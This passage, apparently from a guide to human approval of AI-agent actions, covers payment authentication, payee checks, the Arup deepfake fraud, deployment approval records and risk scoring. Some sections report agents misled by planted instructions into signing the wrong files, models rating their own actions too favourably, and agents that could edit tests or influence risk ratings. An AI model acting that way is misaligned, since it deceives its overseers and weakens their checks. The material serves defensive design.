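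The regulation allows a provider to use a phone or another multi-purpose device instead of a separate one. The provider must reduce the risk of the device being compromised, with measures that include a separated secure environment and a way to detect alterations.

A provider may skip strong authentication for payments to anyone on the payer's list of trusted payees, although creating or changing that list requires it. Another exemption, in Article 17, covers companies that pay through dedicated processes or protocols not available to consumers, provided the national authority is satisfied that these are at least as secure as the ordinary rules require. Direct file connections between a company and its bank are the most likely to qualify. A treasury that uses such a channel can't assume that the bank will ask anyone to confirm the amount and payee, so it should check its contract to find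 out which signatures the bank checks.

A new Payment Services Regulation is close to replacing the present rules but is not yet law. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on it in November 2025. The Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. At the start of November, the Parliament's second reading, the signature and publication were still to come (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Finologee, which sells compliance software to banks, reads the agreed text as generally applying 21 months after it enters into force. On that timetable, the present rules would last until at least late 2028.

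The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text that negotiators settled in April, keeps the link to a specific amount and a specific payee. It leaves the details to new technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. The article on authentication doesn't mention batches, so the future of the batch rule depends on those standards, as does that of the corporate exemption. The EBA may consider whether the payer is a consumer when it designs exemptions, so it could include a similar one.

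The text would also require the payer's and payee's banks to monitor each payment for fraud. If the payer's bank couldn't show that both had done so, it would have to refund the payment.

### New suppliers and changed bank details

All of these rules protect the account number that the payer agreed to, but they don't establish whose account it is. Criminals often take over or imitate the email account of a supplier or an executive and ask for payment into an account of their own. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which calls this business email compromise, recorded 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. The figures exclude frauds that companies never noticed or reported.

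European banks now compare names with account numbers before a transfer. Hamburg Commercial Bank's *Verification of Payee* (2025) describes how this works for companies that use EBICS. The treasury system uploads the payment with a transport signature. The payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own records. Within seconds one of four results comes back:

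- Match: the name belongs to the account.
- Close match: the name is partly the same.
- No match: the name doesn't fit the one that the payee's bank has on record. The account may be a stranger's, or the company may have a wrong or outdated name for the right supplier.
- No check: the comparison wasn't possible, for example because the other bank didn't answer in time.

The result appears in the folder of orders awaiting the signer, so she can see it before she releases the payment. It comes from the banks, and the approval card should take it directly from them, not from the agent.

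Companies may opt out of the check. Hamburg Commercial Bank says it is liable for the comparison if a company opts in, but a company that opts out is fully liable for the accuracy of the payee's details. Opting out saves work on large payment files, where a supplier's trading name might produce a close match every month. A treasury that lets an agent prepare its payments has good reason to opt in and correct the names in its supplier records.

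A name check is good at stopping the simplest fraud, in which the invoice names the real supplier but the account belongs to someone else. It is weaker against a fraudster who has opened an account under a similar company name. It can't detect whether someone else controls the supplier's real account, or whether the company owes the supplier nothing.

The older precaution is a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already held before the request arrived. For a change of bank details, the procedure could run like this:

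1. The agent detects that an invoice or message contains a new account number. It opens a change request and holds all payments to that supplier.
2. An employee finds a phone number in the contract or in a supplier record that predates the request. A number in the message or on the new invoice doesn't count, and neither does a call that the supplier seems to have made.
3. The employee asks a known contact to read out the new account number. Reading it to the contact and asking "is that right?" makes it too easy to say yes.
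4. A second employee approves the change to the supplier record. The card shows the old and new numbers, who made the call, whom they reached and where the phone number came from.
5. The company pays the next invoice as a separate payment, and asks the supplier to confirm that the money arrived before it treats the account as known.

The agent can prepare the file for the call, but an employee has to make the call and record the result. If the agent could mark the call as done, the second employee would be relying on the agent's claim that it took place. Changes to a supplier's phone number need similar care, because a fraudster who changes the phone number first can later pass the check on the account number.

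The phone call takes a few minutes and loses the company some goodwill with suppliers. We can't tell from the FBI's totals how many frauds such calls prevent, because they count only reported fraud. The reason to call is that a fraudster would then also have to control a second channel, one that the company chose.

### A batch of 42 payments

Suppose an agent has prepared the month-end payments for 42 invoices totalling €318,400. Forty are from suppliers the company has paid before at the same accounts. One is from a new supplier, and one is from an existing supplier that has sent new bank details.

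| Group | Payments | Amount | Checks before approval | Payment approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known payees, same accounts | 40 | €268,400 | Three-way match; name check | One for the whole group |
| New payee | 1 | €32,000 | The same, plus a phone call and approval of the new supplier record | Its own |
| Changed bank details | 1 | €18,000 | The same, plus a phone call and approval of the changed record | Its own |
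| Total | 42 | €318,400 | | Three |

The company needs three approvals for payments and two for supplier records. Ideally, no one who approves the supplier records also approves those payments.

For the group approval, the finance manager signs one action record that lists all 40 payees with their account numbers, amounts, dates and invoice numbers. Her signature covers every line, including any she didn't read closely. The card's title gives the total and the number of payments. Below it, she can open the full list, which has the largest payments and the biggest changes since last month at the top.

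If the bank then reports "no match" for one of the 40 payments, say one for €7,400, the agent removes it. The remaining 39 total €261,000 and form a new record, so the manager has to approve again even though nothing was added. This extra approval is a good reason to obtain the name checks before asking her.

Each of the other two payments has its own card. The card for €32,000 shows that the company has never paid this supplier, along with the result of the phone call. The card for €18,000 shows the old account beside the new one. If nobody can reach the second supplier that day, the €18,000 payment waits while the other 41 go out.

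The company could put all 42 payments into one batch and still satisfy the European rule, with a single code tied to the €318,400 total and the 42 account numbers. The manager would then face a long list in which only two payments need much thought. Separating those two lets her spend her time on the €50,000 where a mistake is most likely. The other €268,400 still carries some risk. If the company accepted a fraudulent change of account last month and paid it, the fraudster looks like a known payee this month. The supplier should therefore confirm that the first payment to a changed account arrived.

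With EBICS, the agent would upload three files under its transport signature. A company that opts out of name checks for its large files should still opt in for the two files that each hold a single payment, since those are the riskiest. Hamburg Commercial Bank doesn't check names in an opted-out file, whether it contains one payment or many. With Mercury, the agent would create 42 separate requests, because each request pays one recipient. The company would need its own executor in front of Mercury to offer one approval for the 40 payments that share a file under EBICS.

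### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam but was reassured by a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part. The fraudsters had fabricated all of them from existing recordings. The employee then made 15 transfers to five accounts in Hong Kong, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said its internal systems had not been compromised.

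The Arup employee would have approved all 15 payments even with the best approval device available. The device would have shown the true account and amount for each payment, and each signature would have been valid for only one transfer, but these were the payments the supposed chief financial officer had asked for. At Bybit, the approvers' screens misrepresented the action, whereas the Arup employee intended to make the transfers and was deceived only about the reason for them. A name check might not have helped either, if the fraudsters had given the account holders' real names.

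The other steps of the procedure were more likely to stop the fraud. A three-way match would have required an invoice, an order and a receipt, and a secret transaction is unlikely to have had any of them. The five unfamiliar payees would have needed supplier records, and each record would have required a phone call and a second employee's approval. Most directly, the employee could have called the chief financial officer back on the number in the company directory.

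An agent adds one more risk to a case like this because it can turn an invented reason into a tidy payment file within seconds, with a reference number and a plausible description. To the approver, it then looks as if somebody has already checked the reason. The card should therefore link to the original order and receipt, and show clearly when there are none.

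## Preparing and approving a production deployment

An engineer approving a deployment can't read all of it on one screen, as a finance manager can with a payment, because the software may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The approval card can only identify the software and list what is about to change, so the company has to make sure that production receives the same software that people reviewed and tested.

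### From a source change to a running service

The agent that fixed a bug in an online shop's checkout page saves the change as a commit, one exact version of the source code. Git, the most common program for tracking versions of code, computes the commit's identifier as a digest of the files and of details such as the author and the previous commit. A colleague reviews the commit and merges it into the main branch, the line of development from which the company releases. The build system then produces the build artifact, often a *container image*, which packages a program with the files it needs to run.

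A deployment installs the artifact in an environment, such as test or production. When the program starts, it reads its *configuration*, settings such as the address of the payment provider. Some releases also need a *database migration*, a change to the structure or contents of the stored data, such as a new column for gift-card numbers. If the release goes badly, the engineers may do a *rollback*, which reinstalls the previous version.

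A code reviewer approves source code, while a deployment approver allows one artifact to run in one environment, with particular settings, at a particular time. Good source code can still cause problems in production. A migration that takes a second on a small test database might lock an online shop's order table for twenty minutes, and a wrong setting can send customers' payments to the test system.

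The artifact may also differ from the reviewed source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines for tracing software back to its source, gives the example of the software company SolarWinds, where attackers took over the build platform and added malicious behaviour during each build. Reviewers of the source could not have seen this change.

Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added rules about what a code review approval covers. At the highest level, described in SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must agree to every change, and their approval must cover the final revision. The approval applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository. Both people must be human, so a change written by an agent would need two human reviewers. A company may exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no single person acting alone can influence its identity or code.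 An agent that takes instructions from tickets and emails would be a poor candidate.

### The deployment's action record

The record for the checkout fix might look like this, with shortened and invented identifiers.

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | Checkout, commit a41f | Build system |
| Artifact digest | 7c9e | Build system |
| Test results | 1,214 passed, none failed; no tests changed | Build system |
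| Environment | Production, Europe | Agent's request, checked against a fixed list |
| Configuration changes | Payment timeout: 10 to 15 seconds | Executor, by comparing the proposed settings with the live ones |
| Migration | Adds one column; deletes nothing | Trusted code that reads the migration file |
| Ticket | No. 882, "Gift cards fail at checkout" | Number from the agent, title from the ticket system |
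| Risk level | Medium | The company's rules |
| Rollout plan | 5% of customers, then 25%, then all | A company template that the agent selects |
| Rollback | Return to artifact 2b60 | Executor, from what production is running now |

The agent may choose what to deploy and where, but it doesn't write the facts the engineer relies on. Its explanation goes in a separate box outside the record, as on a payment card. The company's rules determine the risk level from the other fields.

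The agent can influence some values in the record that it doesn't write itself. If it edited the tests as well as the program, a test result of "1,214 passed" is weaker evidence, so the record should mention any changed tests. The agent may also have written the migration file and the proposed settings. Trusted code can describe what they do, but the engineer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

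The build system's fields come with *provenance*, a statement of where, when and how it made the artifact. SLSA separates values supplied from outside, such as the repository and branch, from values the build platform set itself. It treats the outside values as untrusted, so the executor has to compare them with what it expects and should reject any it doesn't recognise. Without this check, the executor could accept correctly signed provenance for an artifact built from the wrong repository. Provenance can also list the outside components used in the build, but the list may be incomplete because SLSA asks only for a best effort.

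SLSA's *Build* defines three levels of assurance. At level 1 the provenance is easy to forge. At level 2 a hosted build platform signs it, which exposes tampering that happens after the build. At level 3 the platform also keeps its signing key away from the build steps that developers write, and prevents one build from influencing another. A company whose agents can edit build scripts should aim for level 3, because those scripts run inside the build.

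### From the build to the last customer

1. Build once. The build system makes the artifact from the merged commit and stores it under its digest. The test environment and production both use this artifact. A second build of the same commit can have a different digest, for instance because it contains a new timestamp or a newer outside component, and the earlier tests would then apply to different software.
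2. Record the origin. The build platform signs the provenance, which ties the digest to the commit.
3. Request approval. The agent submits the artifact digest, environment, settings, ticket number and choice of rollout plan. The executor checks the provenance and completes the record.
4. Sign. An engineer who didn't instruct the agent reads the card on her approval device and signs the record, as for a payment. She can read the code changes on her computer, but she approves only what the device shows.
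5. Admit only that artifact. The executor checks the signature, calculates the digest of the artifact it has fetched, and confirms that production still runs the version named under "rollback". It also uses only the settings and migration in the record.
6. Release to a small share of customers. Engineers call this a canary release. The other customers stay on the old version.
7. Continue, stop or roll back. The executor watches the signals named in the rollout plan. It can return to artifact 2b60 without asking again, because the engineer has already approved that step and its conditions.

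Approving the rollback in advance keeps a faulty checkout page from losing more orders while the company looks for an approver. The approval should cover only the version and conditions in the record. Engineers sometimes repair a failed release with what IBM calls a hotfix, a small, urgent code change outside the normal release cycle. Because a hotfix is new software, it needs its own approval.

Suppose the shop takes 2,000 orders an hour and 1% of checkouts normally fail. A release to 5% of customers sends about 100 checkouts an hour through the new version. The plan tells the executor to roll back if more than five of the first 100 fail. If each checkout fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a rollback is

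$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

The rule has a 94% chance of catching a version that fails 10% of the time. About ten customers would meet the fault in that hour, compared with 200 after a full release. A healthy version would trigger the rule less than once in 1,000 releases. If the fault raises the failure rate only to 3%, the rule catches it 8% of the time, but a later stage that counts 1,000 checkouts and allows 20 failures would catch it about 97% of the time. The early stage can therefore find serious faults quickly, but detecting smaller ones takes more traffic.

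These signals detect only problems that affect what the company measures. A version that charges the wrong tax or sends customers' addresses to a stranger may still complete every checkout without an error.

A database migration can affect every customer even when only 5% have the new version, because both versions usually share one database. Reinstalling the old version doesn't restore a deleted column either. It is safer to add the new column in one deployment and delete the old one in a second, after the company is sure it won't need to go back to the old version. The second deployment needs its own approval, with a plain warning on the approval card that a rollback can't recover the data.

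### A new commit after approval

At 14:05 the engineer approves the record for artifact 7c9e. At 14:12 the agent notices a misspelled error message on the checkout page and corrects it in a new commit, d03b. Two colleagues review and merge the commit, and the build system produces artifact 91aa.

If the agent asks the executor to install 91aa, the old signature doesn't match it and the executor refuses. If the agent sends only the identifier of the approval, the executor installs 7c9e, which contains the spelling mistake. The outcome would be worse if the record named the main branch instead of a commit. "Main" now refers to d03b, so an approval given for one version would allow a different one to be installed.

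The executor asks the engineer for approval again even after a spelling correction, because it can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. The second review can be quick. The executor builds a new record, and the card shows that only one line of text has changed since the version she approved, with the same settings and migration. When she signs, the executor should cancel the unused approval for 7c9e so that nobody can install that version later and bring the mistake back.

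An approval can also become outdated even if the commit stays the same. If another team deploys a different version at 14:10, production no longer runs 2b60, and a rollback to 2b60 would remove the other team's work. The executor detects the difference in step 5 and requests a new record.

### What existing tools approve

In GitHub, a company can require approval before a job deploys to a protected environment. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the reviewer approves a waiting job within a workflow run, a series of automated steps. This approval covers an exact artifact if the company wrote the job to install it by its digest, but if the job builds the software afresh or fetches the latest version, the reviewer can't know what will be deployed.

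GitHub lets a company name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve. According to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), companies have been able to prevent people from approving their own deployments since October 2023. This restriction applies only to whoever started the run, so if the agent starts it under its own account, the person who instructed the agent could still approve it. Administrators can also bypass the protection unless the company turns that option off.

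GitHub's built-in review doesn't require a separate device. GitHub also accepts reviews through its API, so the agent must never have access to a reviewer's credential. A company could add stronger protection by writing a custom protection rule, a feature still in public preview that lets an outside service allow or block a job. That service could check the approval device's signature and the artifact digest, but this protects the deployment only if the job then installs that artifact and nothing else.

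HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud infrastructure, such as servers and databases, from written descriptions. It first produces a plan of what it would create, change or delete. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that a company can save this plan, review it and later apply exactly those changes. In its example, changing one variable forces Terraform to delete a random name and create a new one. The same kind of replacement could destroy a database, so the card should put deletions at the top. The plan shows some values, such as a new server's address, only as "known after apply".

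Terraform suits this division of labour. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* allows for a read-only credential to make the plan and another credential to apply it. The agent can hold the first and the executor the second, if both credentials belong to the same cloud account. Terraform can also output the plan in a structured format, from which trusted code can build the card. The plan file may contain passwords in plain text, so the executor should keep it and send the approver only the card.

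Terraform doesn't check who approved a saved plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats being given the file as approval and applies the plan without asking for confirmation. The company therefore has to add a check that the approval device signed the file's digest. Terraform does reject outdated plans. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each plan contains a serial number for Terraform's record of the infrastructure, which must still match when somebody applies the plan. HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, since applying one invalidates the others.

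According to *Run modes and options*, HashiCorp's hosted service normally waits for a user to confirm a plan before applying it. HashiCorp's guides are inconsistent about whether the service can apply a saved plan when it runs on HashiCorp's own computers. A company should test this, because a new plan made after the review may contain changes that nobody saw.

Binary Authorization, a Google Cloud service, checks container images when somebody tries to deploy them. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, a signer signs an image's digest, and the service admits the image only if the signature is valid. The signer can be a person or an automated process. A company can require several signatures, for example one from the test system and one from an engineer.

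The signature covers the exact image but not the settings, migration or rollout plan. It doesn't name the environment, so a signature meant for testing could admit the image to production if both accept the same key. Separate keys for each environment prevent this where the platform supports separate rules. The company can keep a signing key outside Google's cloud, so it could put the key in an approval device. It would need an app to show the engineer more than a digest. The company should also review the list of exempt images and the emergency override, and make sure the service isn't in test mode, which logs forbidden images but lets them run.

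Staged publishing applies the same idea to software that a company releases for others to install. It became generally available in May 2026 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that an automated process uploads a finished package to a queue, where it waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The company can restrict the process's credential to uploading, so an agent using it can prepare a release but can't publish it.

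The maintainer approves the uploaded package itself and can download and inspect it first. npm's *Staged publishing* also describes a feature, still rolling out gradually, for approving up to 100 packages with one authentication, which makes it easier to approve a list without reading it. Any maintainer with the right to publish may approve, and GitHub introduced no separate role for approvers, so npm doesn't enforce separation of duties. GitHub recommends approving from a trusted device but doesn't require it.

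| Tool | What a person approves | Covers the exact artifact? | Can a company require separate hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub environments | A waiting job | Only if the job fixes the digest | Only with a custom rule |
| Saved Terraform plan | A list of infrastructure changes | Yes, except for values not yet known | Only with an added signature check |
| SLSA provenance | Nothing; the build platform signs | Identifies it, but is not an approval | Not applicable |
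| Binary Authorization | An image digest, if the signer is a person | Yes, but not its settings or migration | Yes, by accepting only a key kept in such a device |
| npm staged publishing | An uploaded package | Yes | No, only two-factor authentication |

None of these tools covers the whole record. A company could combine them, using provenance to link the artifact to its commit and Binary Authorization to block other images. The company's own executor would still have to tie the settings, migration and rollout plan to the same approval.

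### Patches approved before or after the agent works

An engineer can sometimes approve a change before the agent starts. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) compares two cases in which an agent signs a commit with a key held in secure hardware.

In one workflow, the engineer has reviewed an exact patch and asks the agent only to apply it. Before the agent reads anything, she registers the patch's digest with a service the agent can't control. When the agent later requests a signature, the service signs only if the patch's digest matches the registered one, so she doesn't need to be present.

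In the other case, she asks the agent to find and fix a bug. The patch doesn't exist yet, so there is no digest to register. The agent may read hostile instructions in a ticket or web page that then influence the patch it writes. The service therefore asks a person for approval before it signs.

The experiments tested whether planted instructions could make agents sign the wrong document. Keeping the key in a hardware-style keystore (a software substitute in the main tests) did not prevent this, because the agent could still request a signature. Attempts to substitute another document succeeded in 22% of 72 trials across three language models without further checks, and in none with the registered digest. The service also allowed every legitimate task the agents attempted.

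Without a digest to compare, two models misled by tampered tool descriptions signed the wrong file in 87% and 100% of trials. Requiring a person's approval reduced both figures to zero, but no person took part. The requests timed out, and the service counted that as a refusal. The result shows that the service reliably stops and asks for approval, but it doesn't show whether an engineer would recognise a bad patch. Sambrook and Sovio also had a language model judge the requests. It blocked crude substitutions but none of 60 more plausible ones.

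Early approval is most useful when the exact change already exists, such as a security patch that engineers have tested. It can't replace approval of the deployment, because the artifact doesn't exist until the build system has run. The executor can use provenance to find the commit behind the artifact and check that the commit contains the approved patch. The executor has to compare the files rather than commit identifiers, because an identifier also depends on details such as the time of the commit, which nobody knows in advance.

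### Do approvals make releases safer?

Research on software delivery gives engineers a reason to object to outside approval. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves releases. Forsgren, Humble and Kim found in *Accelerate* that outside approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but had no correlation with the change failure rate, the share of deployments that fail. They concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, their data came from surveys conducted between 2014 and 2017.

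Boards also seem to reject few changes. sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarises a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million software changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none during 2019.

This evidence is a good argument against sending every change to a committee, but it doesn't show that approvals are useless. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, notes that companies sometimes create approval boards after a series of failures. Companies with more failures would then be more likely to have boards, which could hide any benefit of the boards in the survey data. A high approval rate might mean that a board isn't paying attention, or that teams withdraw weak proposals before the meeting.

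Research also supports some forms of control. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, recommends that colleagues review changes during development, with automation to catch bad ones. *The New Change Management*, by an analyst at the market-research firm Forrester, found a strong link between effective change management and system availability, but no link between sending all changes to a board and fewer failures.

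A narrow deployment gate is closer to these recommendations. Software checks the digest, provenance and tests on every release, and only riskier releases need approval from an engineer who knows the system. If agents prepare 60 deployments a day and each approval takes four minutes, approving all of them would take four hours, while approving only the six riskiest would take 24 minutes. Requiring a distant manager to sign every routine release would recreate the approval board with a single member, even if the signatures used stronger cryptography.

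None of these studies measured approvals bound to an exact artifact. They also measured failures, not unauthorised releases, which are too rare to affect a failure rate much. The separate device is meant to stop an intruder or a misled agent from deploying software that nobody agreed to. Tests and a gradual release are better than the engineer's signature at finding ordinary bugs, and a company shouldn't expect the signature to reduce them much.

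Agents may make both kinds of protection more necessary. cusy's *DORA Report 2025* summarises a finding that AI increases how much software teams deliver but also makes delivery less stable. A company can check its own results using the change failure rate and the rework rate, which RedMonk (2025) describes as the share of deployments that are unplanned and caused by problems in production. In a quarter with 400 deployments, 20 failures would give a change failure rate of 5%, and 36 unplanned repairs would give a rework rate of 9%. The company should also record how long each release waited for approval and why engineers refused any. If routine releases wait for hours and nobody ever refuses one, the company should let software approve them so that engineers can concentrate on the rest.

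## Calculating a deployment's risk level and acting on it

Before software can approve routine releases, the company has to decide which ones are routine, and it can use a risk level to do this. The company needs to estimate the chance of an incident separately from the harm it would do, because it reduces them in different ways. Better tests and a second reviewer lower the chance, while a gradual release and a working rollback limit the harm.

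Suppose one deployment has a 2% chance of breaking an internal report, which would cost €1,000. Another has a 0.1% chance of destroying customers' order history, which would cost €2 million. The expected losses are €20 and €2,000, so an engineer who rated deployments only by their chance of failure would prioritize the one with the smaller expected loss.

### What goes into the rating

| Input | Effect on the chance of an incident | Effect on the harm |
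|---|---|---|
| Files touched | Rises with the number of files and of people who edit them | Greater if several services share the code |
| Change size | Rises with the lines added and deleted | Little direct effect |
| History | Higher if the same file or folder caused an earlier incident | Earlier incidents show what can go wrong |
| Service importance | Little direct effect | Greater for checkout than for an internal report |
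| Data migration | Higher, because test databases rarely match the real one | Greater, because all customers usually share the data |
| Reversibility | None | Much smaller if the old version can return within minutes |

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical model that Meta built from inputs like these. Meta's engineers chose about a dozen inputs from nearly 100 candidates, partly because developers could understand and act on them. Before that, experts listed risky folders by hand. The list needed constant updating and also flagged changes that only edited a comment, which can't cause an incident.

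Configuration changes need their own risk rating, since changing one line can stop a whole service. Meta reports that code changes cause more of its incidents than any other category and that configuration changes are another large source, and it has built separate models for them.

A deployment may also contain many code changes. If each has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident, independently of the others, a release with 20 of them has a chance of

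$$1-(1-0.002)^{20} \approx 3.9\%$$

Releasing changes in smaller groups lowers the chance for each deployment and makes the faulty change easier to find.

### Why the agent shouldn't rate its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier language models on tasks that included judging code and deciding whether to approve code changes. The models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. This bias was strongest for actions they had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. A company that tests its agent's ratings on old, human-written changes could therefore miss the bias.

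Even an unbiased agent would be a poor choice to rate a deployment's risk. If a low rating lets the deployment skip approval, anyone who misleads the agent can also avoid the approver.

A separate model can rate the risk, but the agent may still influence what that model reads. Meta's language model reads a change's title, test plan and code, all of which the change's author writes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, used only features of the code change. Its best model had an F1 score of 0.846 on Prime Video's data and 0.771 on a public data set. (F1 combines the share of risky changes a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The method needs no information about the author, so it would also work for a new agent with no track record. The researchers had not yet tested it against live outcomes.

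### How Meta's Diff Risk Score works

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change (a "diff") is to cause a serious production incident. It covers only the likelihood part of a risk level, because it doesn't predict how much harm the incident would do.

The 2024 version started from an open language model with 13 billion parameters, which Meta trained further on its own code and past code changes. Abreu and colleagues then trained it on labelled examples drawn from 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. Meta's experts trace the cause of each incident by hand, so these labels are more reliable than those in most such research, which infers the faulty change from the later repair. Because harmful changes were rare, the researchers resampled the training data to include one harmful change for every five harmless ones.

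Each example ended with a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't, and the model learned to produce that digit. For each new change, the system converts the probabilities that the model assigns to the two digits into a score between 0 and 1. The score is useful mainly for ranking changes. A score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of an incident, because harmful changes were far more common in the resampled data than in reality.

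Meta set its thresholds by choosing what share of the changes in this ranking to block. It chose the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, 10% for periods of medium impact on users, and 50% for periods of high impact such as Black Friday. Anyone whose change was blocked could rework it, wait for the period to end or ask a manager for an exception.

Abreu and colleagues tested the models on changes from July to October 2023, 305 of which had caused incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents that each method would have caught.

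| Changes held back | Random choice | Older statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

These figures are now out of date. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model with 70 billion parameters. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how Meta now tunes the score, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of the harmful ones.

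A smaller company can't easily copy this method. Meta had to fine-tune the language model on its labelled examples, and a company with 20 harmful changes a year would need about a century to collect as many. When Meta's researchers left the model unchanged and used the examples only to train a small separate classifier on its output, the result was worse than the older statistical model at every threshold. Researchers at Prime Video had limited success asking a general-purpose model for a rating, although a newer model did better than its predecessor. Until general-purpose models prove good at this, a smaller company is better off with a few written rules based on the inputs above.

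### Most flagged changes are harmless

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 20 would cause an incident. Liu and colleagues put Meta's rate close to this, at about two in a thousand. The company flags the riskiest 5%, or 500 changes. If these include 26.2% of the harmful changes, as in the 2024 test, about five of the 500 are harmful and about 495 are harmless. The company fails to flag the other 15 or so harmful changes.

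The share of flagged changes that are harmful is

$$\frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{share captured}}{\text{share flagged}} = \frac{0.002 \times 0.262}{0.05} \approx 1\%$$

The next table applies the same calculation to all three thresholds, rounded to whole changes.

| Flagged | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Harmful but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 495 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 992 | 12 |
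| 5,000 | 18 | 4,982 | 2 |

The score is still informative, since a change in the top 5% is nearly seven times as likely to cause an incident as one below it. But an engineer who checks flagged changes will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. If each extra review takes 20 minutes, the 500 reviews take 167 hours, or 33 hours for each harmful change, even if reviewers recognise all five.

A low score doesn't prove that a change is safe either, because three-quarters of the harmful changes fall below the 5% threshold. Low-scoring changes still need tests and a gradual release, which don't depend on the score being right.

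With so many false alarms, engineers also need a warning to show them where to look. Meta's review tool gives reasons, such as earlier incidents in the same files, and suggests actions, such as writing a fuller test plan or splitting up the change. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the parts of the code that the language model had given the most attention. The two highest-ranked blocks contained a faulty line in 53.85% of past changes that had caused outages, and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. But 48 of the 55 developers who chose to send feedback were negative, and some complained that the tool highlighted test files or routine code. The group is too small and self-selected to show how most developers felt, but Meta can fix the faults they described.

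### Two trials of extra review

Nearly all flagged changes are harmless, so blocking them outright would mostly delay harmless work. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which Meta tested a milder response.

The first trial lasted five weeks and covered 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5%, excluding configuration changes. Meta assigned them at random to two groups: 7,981 went through the usual review, and 7,813 also got an additional reviewer chosen by software. In the second group, a change's author saw a warning when trying to merge it if it was still high-risk and neither that reviewer nor another highly recommended one had approved it. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

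| Measure | Change with the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.09% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Long comments | +9% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Reviewers' length of service | +2.21% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to merging | +0.45% |
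| Rejections | No significant difference |

All these percentages are relative. For example, if 20 in 100 risky changes had fallen below the threshold under the usual review, about 22 would have with the extra reviewer. The 0.45% delay, which Paraspatki and colleagues call reviewing time in their summary, is very small for an additional reviewer. Authors also abandoned more changes although reviewers didn't reject more, which suggests that some authors gave up because of comments or the warning itself.

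Engineers complained that the software often chose the wrong reviewer. It had learned to predict who would respond to a review request, which favours people who respond often over people who know the code. Meta trained a replacement to favour people who had recently worked with the author and on the files under review.

The second trial compared the two versions for two weeks on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. With the new version, recommended reviewers commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more changes, and reviewers spent 10.79% more time reading. The share of changes that ended below the threshold didn't differ significantly, nor did the time to merge. Meta adopted the new version. More acceptances suggest that the recommended reviewers took part, but don't show that they found more faults.

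Both trials measured review and the model's own score, not incidents avoided. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in these measures may not lead to fewer incidents. An author might lower the score without making the change safer, particularly after learning which edits clear the warning.

Measuring incidents directly would take a much larger trial. At the rates in the 2024 paper, each half of the first trial would contain about 70 harmful changes. An extra reviewer who prevented a tenth of them would avoid seven incidents, and chance could easily produce a difference that large between the halves.

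### Should AI authorship raise the level?

Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out (Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a trend of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

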